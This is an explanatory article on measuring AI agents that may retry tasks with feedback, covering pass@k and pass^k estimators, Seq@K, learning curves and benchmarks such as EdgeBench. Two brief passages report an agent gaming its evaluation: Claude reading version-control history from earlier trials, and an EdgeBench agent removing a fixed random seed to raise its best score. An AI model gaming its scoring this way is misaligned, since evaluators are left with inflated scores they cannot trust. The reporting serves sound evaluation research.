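# Measuring what an AI system can reach with repeated attempts and feedback

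## What is measured when a system may try again?

A trained AI model can do better on a task without further training if it may work longer, try again, or see what went wrong the last time. Engineers call the computation that a model uses while working on a task its *inference compute*, or test-time compute. They usually count it in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that the model reads and writes. Researchers have paid little attention to it in most tests of AI models. A typical test gives the model one try at each task, under a modest limit, and reports the percentage of tasks that it passed. That suits a program that answers questions better than it suits the programs now in use that work for hours or days, run their own code, read the error messages and start over. For those programs, a higher score after more tries can mean several different things.

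### One coding task and its parts

Suppose anyone can get into an account on a website by leaving the password field empty. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses the repair of a fault like this as a worked example, and nearly every term in the field applies to some part of it.

The repair is done by a *language model*, a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. Its general abilities depend on its *weights*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights, but using the model afterwards, called *inference*, does not. The model's ability to repair this particular website also depends on its *context*, the text it has in front of it at that moment, such as the bug report, the relevant files and its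 own earlier output. The context can hold only a limited amount of text. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used models with room for at least 200,000 tokens. Once a run passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part of the record with a summary so that work could continue, a step called *context compaction*.

A model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file or restart a server. A *scaffold*, which many authors call a harness, is software that reads the model's output, carries out the commands in it, puts the results back into the context and prompts the model for the next step. Model and scaffold together make an *agent*, so any test of an agent tests both. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, counts as scaffold every fixed part of the agent other than the model's weights, including the standing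 instructions at the top of every prompt.

A *verifier*, or grader, must then check whether the repair worked. For the login fault, it can be two small programs, one that submits an empty password and one that submits no password. The site must refuse both. For work that no program can check, the verifier may be a person or a second language model with a list of criteria. A good verifier checks the actual outcome, not the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books travel, the verifier should check whether the reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent tells the customer in its closing message.

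### Changing one condition at a time

In the usual test, the agent gets a clean copy of the website's code, makes one *attempt*, and submits a result, which the verifier passes or fails. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software faults, works this way. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking tests that already succeeded. The score is the share of tasks passed.

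The mildest change is to let the agent think and work for longer within its single attempt. It can read more of the code, start the site, try the login page and fix its own mistakes before submitting anything. Only the *budget*, meaning the limit on tokens, time, money or attempts, has increased. If the old limit stopped the agent halfway through, the recorded failure showed only that the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compare such tests to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

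The next setup keeps the attempts short but allows ten of them, each starting from a clean copy of the code with no access to the others. The task counts as solved if any of the ten passes. Attempts can easily lose this independence by accident. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found Claude reading the version-control history left behind by earlier, nominally separate trials, which gave it an unfair advantage on some tasks.

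*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares independent attempts, each starting from the bare task, with sequential attempts, each starting from the task plus every earlier answer and the feedback on it. For the login page, the feedback might be the single word "failed", a report that the site still accepts a missing password, or a reviewer's remark that the new code checks for an empty string but not for a missing password. The reviewer's remark gives the agent a good part of the fix. McFadyen and colleagues used a halfway arrangement as one of their two conditions. The agent may submit repeatedly within a run, but is told only that its answer has been saved, so it can look back over its earlier answers without knowing whether any of them was right.

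Finally, the agent may carry notes from one attempt to the next. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to six attempts at tasks on web pages. After each failure the software reset the page, and the agent started again with either no memory or a written account of what had gone wrong. Both groups shared the same first attempt, so any later difference came from the notes or from chance. The notes did not reliably help. On WebShop, a simulated online store, one method of note-keeping raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 nano from 39% to 55%, while another lowered that of GLM-4.7-FlashX from 50% to 39%. A wrong diagnosis in the notes can keep later attempts on a bad route that a fresh start might have avoided.

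None of these variations changes the model's weights. Anything the agent "learns" about the login page must be in its context or in a file that the scaffold loads back into the context, and it is lost if somebody deletes the file.

### Three ways for a score to rise

With more attempts, an agent is more likely to succeed at least once, even if it learns nothing between them. If it has a 30% chance of repairing the page on any one try, it has a 76% chance of at least one success in four tries.

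A larger token budget also lets an agent finish longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs for a cybersecurity or software task grow with the time a skilled person would take, so a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could complete one simulated network attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. Repeated attempts at a tenth of that budget would presumably have run out of tokens before finishing.

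The agent may also learn from any feedback it gets. For example, a report that the site still accepts a missing password changes what the agent does in its next attempt.

A long run usually mixes all three. The most natural way to plot one is by its *best-so-far score* (the highest score reached up to each moment), which cannot go down and tends to rise whichever cause is at work. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 day-long tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, checks for this by comparing one continuous 12-hour run with six separate two-hour runs that shared nothing. Equal total time removes the advantage of extra tries but not of room, since a job that needs five hours can fit only in the continuous run.

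Some evidence suggests that how much a system gains from repeated attempts alone does not predict how much it gains from attempts with feedback. Yen and colleagues measured how much attempts two to five added, with and without feedback, for 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The correlation between the two gains was −0.08, which is close to zero. The sample is small, and the feedback was the most helpful non-binary kind for each pairing, but the result counts against treating extra attempts as a substitute for a feedback loop.

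### Four quantities under one word

People who ask how good an agent is may want any of four numbers, and these can rank two agents in opposite orders. For example, imaginary agent A always solves the same five of ten tasks and never solves the other five, while imaginary agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task. On a first try, both solve half the tasks on average. If each agent gets ten independent tries per task, the share of tasks solved at least once is still 50% for A but above 99% for B. If a task counts only when all ten tries succeed, A still scores 50%, while B drops to about 0.1%.

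*First-try success* matters to someone who will use the result without checking it, or who cannot undo a bad attempt. One example is a shopkeeper who asks an agent to fix the login page and has no test programs.

*Success at least once* matters when failures do little harm and a reliable verifier can pick out the good attempt. Evaluators call this measure *pass@k*, where k is the number of independent attempts. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can discard 99 bad proofs and keep the good one. Someone attacking a computer network can also discard failures, because one working break-in is enough, so people who assess dangerous abilities are interested in pass@k.

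*Success every time* matters to a company that lets an agent handle refunds, because each customer needs their own refund handled correctly. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in three in a row. Its chance of at least one success in those three trials is about 98%.

*Speed of improvement* matters to a firm about to give an agent a week of work in unfamiliar code, where the agent's starting level may matter less than how much it learns from each day's errors. *EdgeBench* measures this speed as the points gained in the first two hours. It applied this measure to 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, near 7 points out of 100, so that a model with more prior knowledge would not be mistaken for a fast learner.

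Measuring success at least once gives full credit for a single fluke. McFadyen and colleagues therefore use two measures. A task is within a model's *reach* if at least two of five runs solve it, and the model's *reliability* is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. Agent A above has short reach and perfect reliability, while agent B has longer reach and lower reliability.

### Retrying one task, or getting better at the next

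An agent that repairs the login page on its fourth try has learned something about that page. Testing whether it will later do better on the checkout page requires a separate experiment.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) builds such experiments around hidden regularities that several problems share. In one experiment, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns points for those it leaves unused. If it remembers which prices are in cents, it needs fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the table names change, so some of what the agent remembers becomes false. To separate learning from general skill, the experimenters also run the same agent on the same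 questions with its memory wiped each time, and subtract that score from its score with memory. They call the difference the *gain*.

Keeping experience from earlier projects can help an agent work faster without improving its final result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of small machine-learning projects, each with a default time limit of 30 minutes. They compared agents that kept their files and history with agents that started each project blank. A quarter of the way into the time limit, the agents with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Comparing only final scores would therefore miss most of the early advantage, which would be very valuable under a ten-minute deadline.

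"The next task" can mean a familiar kind of task with new details or a kind the agent has never met. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested both with grid puzzles that each follow a hidden rule. Each wrong answer and each worked example added to the agent's penalty, so learning would lower the penalty. When the model GLM-5.3 Flash had expert instructions on what to write down, its penalty fell by 74% on new puzzles that followed rules it had already met. On rules it had not met, the reduction was 7%, with a margin of error that includes zero. Training a smaller model's weights reduced the penalty on unfamiliar rules by 29%. At least on puzzles of this sort, notes kept by a model with fixed weights seemed more like a record of solved problems than a growing skill.

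### Capability under a stated protocol

Each of these numbers depends on the test set-up as well as the model. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands to a computer, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the machine set-ups with the most and the fewest resources. Its engineers write that agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test". *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found something similar for scaffolds. At the standard time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in the scaffold Codex than in a rival, Terminus-2, but most of the gap closed when the testers extended the limit, which suggests that Codex's advantage was largely speed.

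For an agent that may try again, *capability* therefore means performance under a stated protocol and budget. To be complete, the claim "this agent can repair the login page" must include the model, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the tokens or hours allowed, the feedback after each failure, what the agent keeps between attempts, and the verifier. Changing any of these may change the score. AISI points out that if the score was still rising when the budget ran out, it is a lower bound.

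## How are repeated attempts scored?

The standard score for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score for a whole test is the average pass@k over its tasks. Evaluators don't know p, so they must estimate pass@k from a record of which attempts passed.

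### Estimating pass@k

One method is to make exactly k attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any of them passes. This is right on average but noisy, because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that later papers use instead. They tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 short Python problems. They made 200 attempts at each problem and used them to calculate the expected results for smaller batches, reporting values of k up to 100.

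Suppose an agent makes n attempts and c of them succeed. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k attempts that one can pick from the n. A group contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k attempts failed, every group must include a success, and the estimate is 1.

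Suppose an agent tries to repair the login page 20 times and succeeds twice, and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 15,504 possible sets of five attempts from the 20, and 8,568 of those sets contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.447.

Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula for pass@k gives too low an answer on average, as Chen and colleagues show. For two successes in 20 attempts, the rate is 10%, and the formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.410. This is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the 20 and putting each one back before drawing the next, so the same failure can be counted twice. About 42% of the time, five such draws include a repeat. Chen and colleagues' estimator instead averages over all groups of five different attempts. The attempts in any such group all fail with probability (1 − p)^5, where p is the true success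 rate, so the estimate is correct on average.

A small example shows the bias. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has a true pass@2 of 0.75. In two attempts, it gets no successes a quarter of the time, one half the time and two a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in those cases, for a weighted average of 0.625. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75.

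An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many repeats of the whole evaluation, but any single estimate can be well off. If the agent's true chance of repairing the login page in one attempt is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.410 and the estimate of 0.447 is slightly high. The same agent would fail all 20 times in about 12% of evaluations and get an estimate of zero. Over all possible evaluations of this agent, the unbiased estimator averages 0.410 and the shortcut about 0.378. The shortcut's underestimate shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory using it could make its model look better just by running more attempts. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k.

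The estimate for one task is very rough. In the login example, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.23. Averaging over a hundred similar tasks would cut this to about 0.02. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on a different family of language models, recommends making two to four times as many attempts as the largest k of interest. The estimator does not work when k is larger than n. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that, without further assumptions, n attempts per task generally do not provide enough information to determine pass@k for larger k, however many tasks the test contains.

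When a system fails every attempt at a task, the usual formula estimates its chance of success as zero with a standard error of zero, which makes the result look certain. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that this does not establish that the true chance is zero. The task may also be broken, which Anthropic says is the most likely explanation when a leading model fails all of a hundred trials.

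### What pass@k takes for granted

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, but someone still has to find the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score from having an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k answers. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when they used the real tests to choose among 100 attempts. When they instead chose the answer with the highest average probability per token under the model, it solved 44.5%. Most of the apparent gain from 100 attempts therefore depended on having a verifier as good as the tests used for scoring.

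The attempts must also be interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states this condition as a reset before each trial, with nothing left in the outside world from earlier trials. If an agent books a hotel room on its first attempt, the room may no longer be available, which would make a second attempt impossible.

The best settings for the model can also depend on k. *Temperature* controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. For one small version of Codex, a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, since variety helps when only one answer has to work. Reporting pass@100 for an agent tuned for single attempts will therefore understate what it could have done with a hundred.

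### When every attempt must succeed

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter score for customer-service agents, *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"). This is the chance that all k independent attempts succeed, or p^k for a single task with success rate p. Its estimator comes from the same counting argument. If c of n attempts succeed, the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes is C(c, k)/C(n, k).

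If an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts, 3,003 of the 15,504 possible groups of five attempts contain only successes, so pass^5 is about 0.194. One group contains only failures, so pass@5 is about 0.9999. The shortcut is also biased for pass^k, but upwards. It gives 0.75^5, or about 0.237, because it can count the same success more than once.

With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k are equal, and they move apart as k grows. Anthropic's description, in which pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to zero by ten attempts, fits a single task that the agent solves about half or three-quarters of the time. Whole benchmarks behave differently because they mix tasks that an agent almost always solves with tasks that it almost never solves. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of auditing tasks, gives results for eight independent runs of each model. The table compares Claude Opus 5.5's results with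 the scores of an imaginary agent that has a 69% chance of solving each task.

| Attempts (k) | Opus 5.5, pass@k | Opus 5.5, pass^k | Imaginary agent, pass@k | Imaginary agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Since there were eight runs, the last row can be read directly. Opus 5.5 passed 44% of the tasks in all eight runs, failed 13% in all eight, and passed the remaining 43% in some runs but not others. The plain average of 69% does not show this split.

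Models with similar average scores can differ widely in how consistently they pass the same task. On these audit tasks, Kimi K3 passed 29% of single attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28%. But Gemini passed 18% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi passed no task in all eight. That consistency is a good reason to prefer Gemini for an auditing program that runs unattended.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and let each model attempt every task 20 times. An attempt passed only if the final records were right and nothing else had changed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts, solving 89.4% of the tasks at least once but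 only 10.9% every time. Qwen's main shortfall on these tasks is therefore reliability, since it can already complete most of them.

Comparing the scores can also show what extra training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training by trial and reward on tasks of this kind. Its single-attempt success rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business areas. At five attempts the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at 20 it had almost vanished. They read this as a sign that the training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. That seems plausible, but pass@20 was already near 90%, which left little room to detect any increase in the range of tasks it could solve.

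### Why the averaging must come last

Pass@k and pass^k both have to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which three-quarters of the tasks have a 20% chance of success and the rest have an 80% chance, so the average chance is 35%. Putting 35% into the formula for pass@5 gives 0.88, which is too high, since averaging the tasks' own values gives 0.75. For pass^5, the average chance gives 0.005, which is too low, since the tasks' own values average 0.08. A reader therefore cannot work out either score from a published single-attempt score alone.

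Extra attempts are also no substitute for extra tasks. They make the estimate of an agent's success rate on the tested tasks more precise, but provide no information about how it would do on others. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained a mean success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for generalizing beyond those 20 tasks was 7.3 points.

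### Seq@K: attempts with feedback

Pass@k and pass^k both assume that an agent learns nothing between attempts, which is not how people usually work, or how most agents work now. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that real programming involves trying things and fixing bugs, and offered many independent samples as an approximation. Earlier, *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) measured the share of programs that a system could get right within a fixed number of trials. This was in one way closer to real practice, because when a program failed to compile, the system used the error message to work out which line to change next. The best method succeeded on 44.7% of programs within 100 trials.

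*Seq@K*, from Yen and colleagues, applies this idea to language models. After a failure, the model sees the task again along with the *interaction history*. Before attempt t, this history is (Y₁, F₁), …, (Yₜ₋₁, Fₜ₋₁), where each Y is an earlier answer and each F is the feedback on it. In their experiments, the model also sees a note on how many attempts it has. The run stops at the first success or after K failures. Seq@K is the expected share of tasks that end in success.

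Let qₜ be the chance that attempt t succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. For a single task,

Seq@K = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_K).

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of repairing the login page on its first attempt, and each round of feedback adds ten percentage points, so its chances over five attempts are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.15, so Seq@5 is about 0.85. Five independent attempts at 0.1 each would give a pass@5 of about 0.41. The chances can also fall from one attempt to the next if the failed answers in the context mislead the model, and Seq@K can then end up below pass@K.

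On a whole benchmark, the success rate at each attempt is harder to interpret. The tasks that remain after each round are the harder ones, so the rate drops even if the agent doesn't change. In the mixed population above, the average success rate is 35%, but a second independent attempt at the tasks an agent fails at first succeeds only about 25% of the time. If feedback kept the rate at 35% on the second attempt, the agent would be doing better, even though the rate hadn't risen.

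Seq@K also takes more compute to measure precisely. The fifth attempt depends on the first four, so an evaluator cannot regroup the attempts as Chen's estimator does. One run gives a single yes or no for each task at each value of K, and to get a better estimate, the evaluator must run the whole sequence again. An evaluator who reports Seq@K must also say what feedback the model got and how much of the history it kept.

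### How Seq@K changes the ranking of models

Yen and colleagues tested 16 models on seven benchmark variants, which covered following instructions, reasoning from specialist documents, medical advice, research reports and coding. They ran between three and ten of the models on each variant. In the main comparisons, the models had five attempts.

The order of the models often changed when they received feedback. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 50% of the tasks within five independent attempts, the lowest score of seven models. With feedback on which requirements it had missed, it solved every task and tied for first place with three other models. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 33.3 percentage points to 6.7. However, the test had become too easy to separate the top four models, and it had only 30 tasks, so a gap of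 6.7 points is two tasks.

On HumanEval Pro, a set of coding problems, the gap widened from 10.8 to 51.7 points. Here the feedback showed the models up to two failed tests and their expected outputs.

| Model | pass@5 | Seq@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 89.2% |

Gemini is the weakest of the four models on independent attempts, where the other three are almost level, but with feedback it is a close second and far ahead of two of them. The 95% interval for the change in the gap is 12.5 to 52.5 points, so the gap probably did widen, even with only 40 tasks, but the size of the change is very uncertain. On MBPP Pro, a similar set of 45 problems, the gap grew from 18.5 to 31.1 points, but the interval for that change includes zero.

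Some of the jump on these coding problems may come from defects in the problems themselves. In 15 of the original 100, the tests called a function whose name the prompt never gave, so a model could pass only by guessing the name or reading it in the feedback. Yen and colleagues removed those 15 but say that other kinds of defects may remain. Any such defect would lower pass@5 and make Seq@5 look better by comparison.

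### Choosing a model, and what it costs

A changed ranking matters most to someone who has to pick a model. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who tries the four coding models on a few problems, keeps the one with the highest score, and uses it with feedback on new problems. They split each coding benchmark in half, drew ten trial problems from one half, and measured the chosen model's Seq@5 on the other half. Then they swapped the halves and repeated this over many random draws.

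On HumanEval Pro, developers who chose a model by pass@5 got one that solved 70.8% of the new problems on average. Those who chose by Seq@3, which allows only three attempts with feedback, got one that solved 96.8%. On MBPP Pro, the figures were 90.2% and 98.4%. The 95% intervals for both gains exclude zero but are wide, from 7 to 45 points on HumanEval Pro and from 2 to 20 on MBPP Pro.

Unsurprisingly, a trial with feedback is the better guide to work done with feedback, and it also cost no more. Each later attempt costs more because the model has to read all the earlier ones, but the runs tend to succeed and stop sooner. The trials on HumanEval Pro cost $0.805 on average with Seq@3 and $1.015 with pass@5. On MBPP Pro they cost $0.383 and $0.407, a difference small enough to be chance. The three-attempt scores came from the first three attempts of runs in which the model had been told it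 had five, and a model that expects only three might behave differently.

Feedback also produced more success for the same money in actual use, at least on the two benchmarks for which Yen and colleagues plotted cost against success. The difference was largest on a set of 28 specialist reasoning tasks, where no model solved more than about 14% within five independent attempts. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 7% to 50%. The comparison favors feedback because the critic that wrote the comments could see the grading criteria, and because the costs exclude running the critic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes dividing the full cost, including failed attempts and the effort of reviewing them, by the number of successes. On that measure the advantage would be smaller, and it might disappear if a human expert had to write the comments.

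### How far pass@5 predicts Seq@5

Pass@5 is somewhat useful as a guide to Seq@5. Yen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.68 between the two scores across 26 model-benchmark pairs, excluding coding. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores rank the pairs in the same order. They attribute the agreement to the first attempt, which is nearly the same under both protocols. The gains after that attempt show almost no correlation.

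Differences between the benchmarks probably explain a good part of the 0.68 correlation as well. All seven AdvancedIF pairings score higher than all 19 others on both measures, which raises the correlation whether or not pass@5 distinguishes between models on the same tasks. The near-zero correlation between the gains is also weak evidence, because the extra independent attempts added nothing in 11 of the 26 pairings and the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31.

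Most of these pairings are based on about 30 tasks, and three on only ten, so the results are noisy. On AdvancedIF, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 43% of first attempts under one protocol and 57% under the other, although the prompts differed only in the note about the number of attempts. This 14-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst models on the same benchmark once they had feedback.

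## What does a learning curve show?

Seq@5 is a single number, so it doesn't show whether the successes came on the second attempt or the fifth. A *learning curve* does show this, because it plots a system's score against the number of attempts it has made, or the time it has worked, while receiving feedback. Researchers drew such curves for people and animals long before they had language models to test. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) defines the standard case as one in which a learner repeats the same actions under constant conditions and with an unchanging goal. If the conditions or the goal change during the run, the curve may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to learning.

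Drawing a learning curve requires choosing what to put on the horizontal axis, which score to record, and how to average over runs and tasks. These choices can reverse the ranking of two systems.

### Attempts, tokens, money or hours

Attempts are the natural unit when each one ends in a verdict, as in the experiments of Yen and colleagues, but they are a poor measure of effort, since an attempt may take ten seconds or ten hours. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared seven agents on research and engineering tasks, with three runs per task. GPT-5.5 used an average of 3.2 million tokens per task and a GLM model used 29.4 million, so comparing them at equal numbers of attempts gives the GLM model about nine times as much reading and writing.

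Tokens measure the work more directly and do not depend on server speed, but the total depends on which tokens are counted. An agent sends its whole context back to the model at every step, and providers usually store, or *cache*, the part they have already processed. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) allowed each agent 100 million tokens per task, including cached ones. In one agent's shortest session on a packing puzzle, only about 3 million of those were uncached. They argue that the totals with and without cached tokens grow in proportion over a long session, so the choice hardly affects the shape of one agent's curve. The choice matters more when comparing different kinds of system, and they switched to uncached tokens when they compared that agent with programs that send many short prompts.

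Plotting performance against money spent puts large and small models on one scale, which is useful to a buyer. But a price cut moves the whole curve to the left even if the agent's behavior is unchanged.

Measuring progress in hours is useful to anyone waiting for a result, and it allows comparisons with people, who do not use tokens. However, elapsed time also includes delays from slow servers and outages. In *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.4 was interrupted far more often than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. *EdgeBench* kept the lost time in its results on the grounds that real users face the same interruptions. That is fair for estimating what a customer would have got in 12 hours, but less fair for measuring what the model can do.

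A learning curve can also flatten because agents stop before their time runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of the time. These runs could gain no more points after stopping, which accounts for 28% of the late flattening of the average curve. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 stopped earliest. They ranked sixth and seventh in points gained per unit of time allowed, but first and second per unit of time worked.

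Measuring progress against working time favors an agent that stops early, because the first gains are usually the quickest. But when Zheng and colleagues compared all seven models over the same early stretch, from 5% to 20% of the time limit, the same two still ranked first and third. These two models seem to work fast and stop early, and a score at the deadline shows only the combined effect of speed and stopping early.

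### Why the best score so far rises without learning

Most learning curves for long tasks record the best-so-far score. If attempt i has score sᵢ and finishes after the system has spent bᵢ hours or tokens, the best-so-far score at budget b is

S(b) = max{sᵢ : bᵢ ≤ b}.

An agent that remembers nothing between attempts can still appear to learn. If its score on each attempt is a random number between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, its expected best score after n attempts is 100n/(n + 1), which is 50 after one attempt, 67 after two, 83 after five and 91 after ten. A plot of the best score so far makes the agent look like a quick learner approaching its limit, even though a plot of its expected score on each attempt is a flat line at 50.

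Liu and colleagues prove a more general result. If all attempts are independent, come from the same distribution and never tie, the best of n attempts beats the best of m other attempts with probability n/(n + m), because each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to score highest. The best of ten attempts therefore beats a single attempt about 91% of the time. That is a lead of 400 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Every further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400 points, so repetition alone produces a steady climb on such a chart.

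An experiment with real models shows the same gap between best and typical scores. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules and had agents play each game five or ten times in a row. In one condition, the agent kept nothing from one game to the next. Claude Opus 5 had an average peak of 53.4 points in this condition, but its average over all games was 36.6. It scored 5.1 points lower in its last few games than in its first few. Kimi K3 had a peak of 54.7 and an average of 31.9, with almost no change from start to finish. The peaks alone would not show that neither model had improved.

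Like pass@k, the best-so-far score suits a user who can keep the best result, but not one who is left with whatever state the last attempt produced. Zheng and colleagues used recorded AutoLab runs to work out what would happen if the software started a fresh run whenever an agent quit early. Restarting added 4.4 points if the software kept the best result, but scored 7.7 points below a single run if it kept the final state of the last attempt.

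Best-so-far scoring also rewards an agent for making its results more erratic. While developing a task based on the computer game NetHack, the *EdgeBench* team found that an agent had removed a fixed random seed after noticing that more variation improved its chance of a high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The team revised or dropped the tasks where it found such tricks, and now scores tasks with random outcomes over several hidden seeds.

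### EdgeBench's day-long runs

*EdgeBench*, which ByteDance published in July 2026, is built around learning curves from about 38,000 hours of agent work. Of its 134 tasks, 39 come from science and machine learning, 36 from software engineering, 19 from combinatorial optimization (such as finding good routes or schedules), 19 from professional office work, 13 from formal mathematics and 8 from games. Human experts would need an estimated 57 hours per task on average.

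The agent works in a sealed environment that contains the task materials and some tests, which it can run any number of times. A second environment, which the agent cannot access, contains the hidden tests. When the agent submits its work, the software copies it to the second environment, scores it and returns the feedback that the task allows, such as a score or a list of failed cases. The agent can keep working while it waits.

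The software also takes a snapshot of the agent's work at fixed intervals and sends it to the hidden judge. The agent doesn't see the results, so the snapshots record its progress during long gaps between submissions without giving it extra help. If the agent tries to finish early, the software prompts it to continue, which removes most of the flat stretches that early stopping causes on AutoLab.

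Five models, all at or near the frontier in mid-2026, each had three 12-hour runs at every task. These are their average best-so-far scores out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Gain from 2 to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
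| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

After two hours, every model had reached at least 69% of its 12-hour score. A two-hour test would have ranked the models in the same order but understated their 12-hour scores by 8 to 12 points each. Even after 12 hours, GLM-5.1 scored lower than Opus 4.8 had after two.

Opus 4.8's 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 at 12 hours deserves less weight because the two models ran in different scaffolds and Opus mostly had a much longer context. On a subset of tasks, the longer context alone added more than 2.9 points.

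An overall average also depends on the mix of tasks. GLM-5.1 finished behind GPT-5.4 overall but beat it on office work, 43.5 to 38.8, so a test with more office work and less mathematics could have reversed their order. A point may also mean different things on different tasks, or even at different places on one task's scale. Liu and colleagues give the example of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Raising the sum from 1 to 2 is trivial, but raising it from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record. They therefore use only the order of the scores on each task and convert the wins and losses into ratings. This avoids comparing unlike points but ignores the size of each improvement.

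### Single runs stall and jump

One *EdgeBench* task is to reconstruct, from the detectors' raw data, the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours of work. Only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The other 197 left the curve flat or almost flat, even when a submission was worse than an earlier one.

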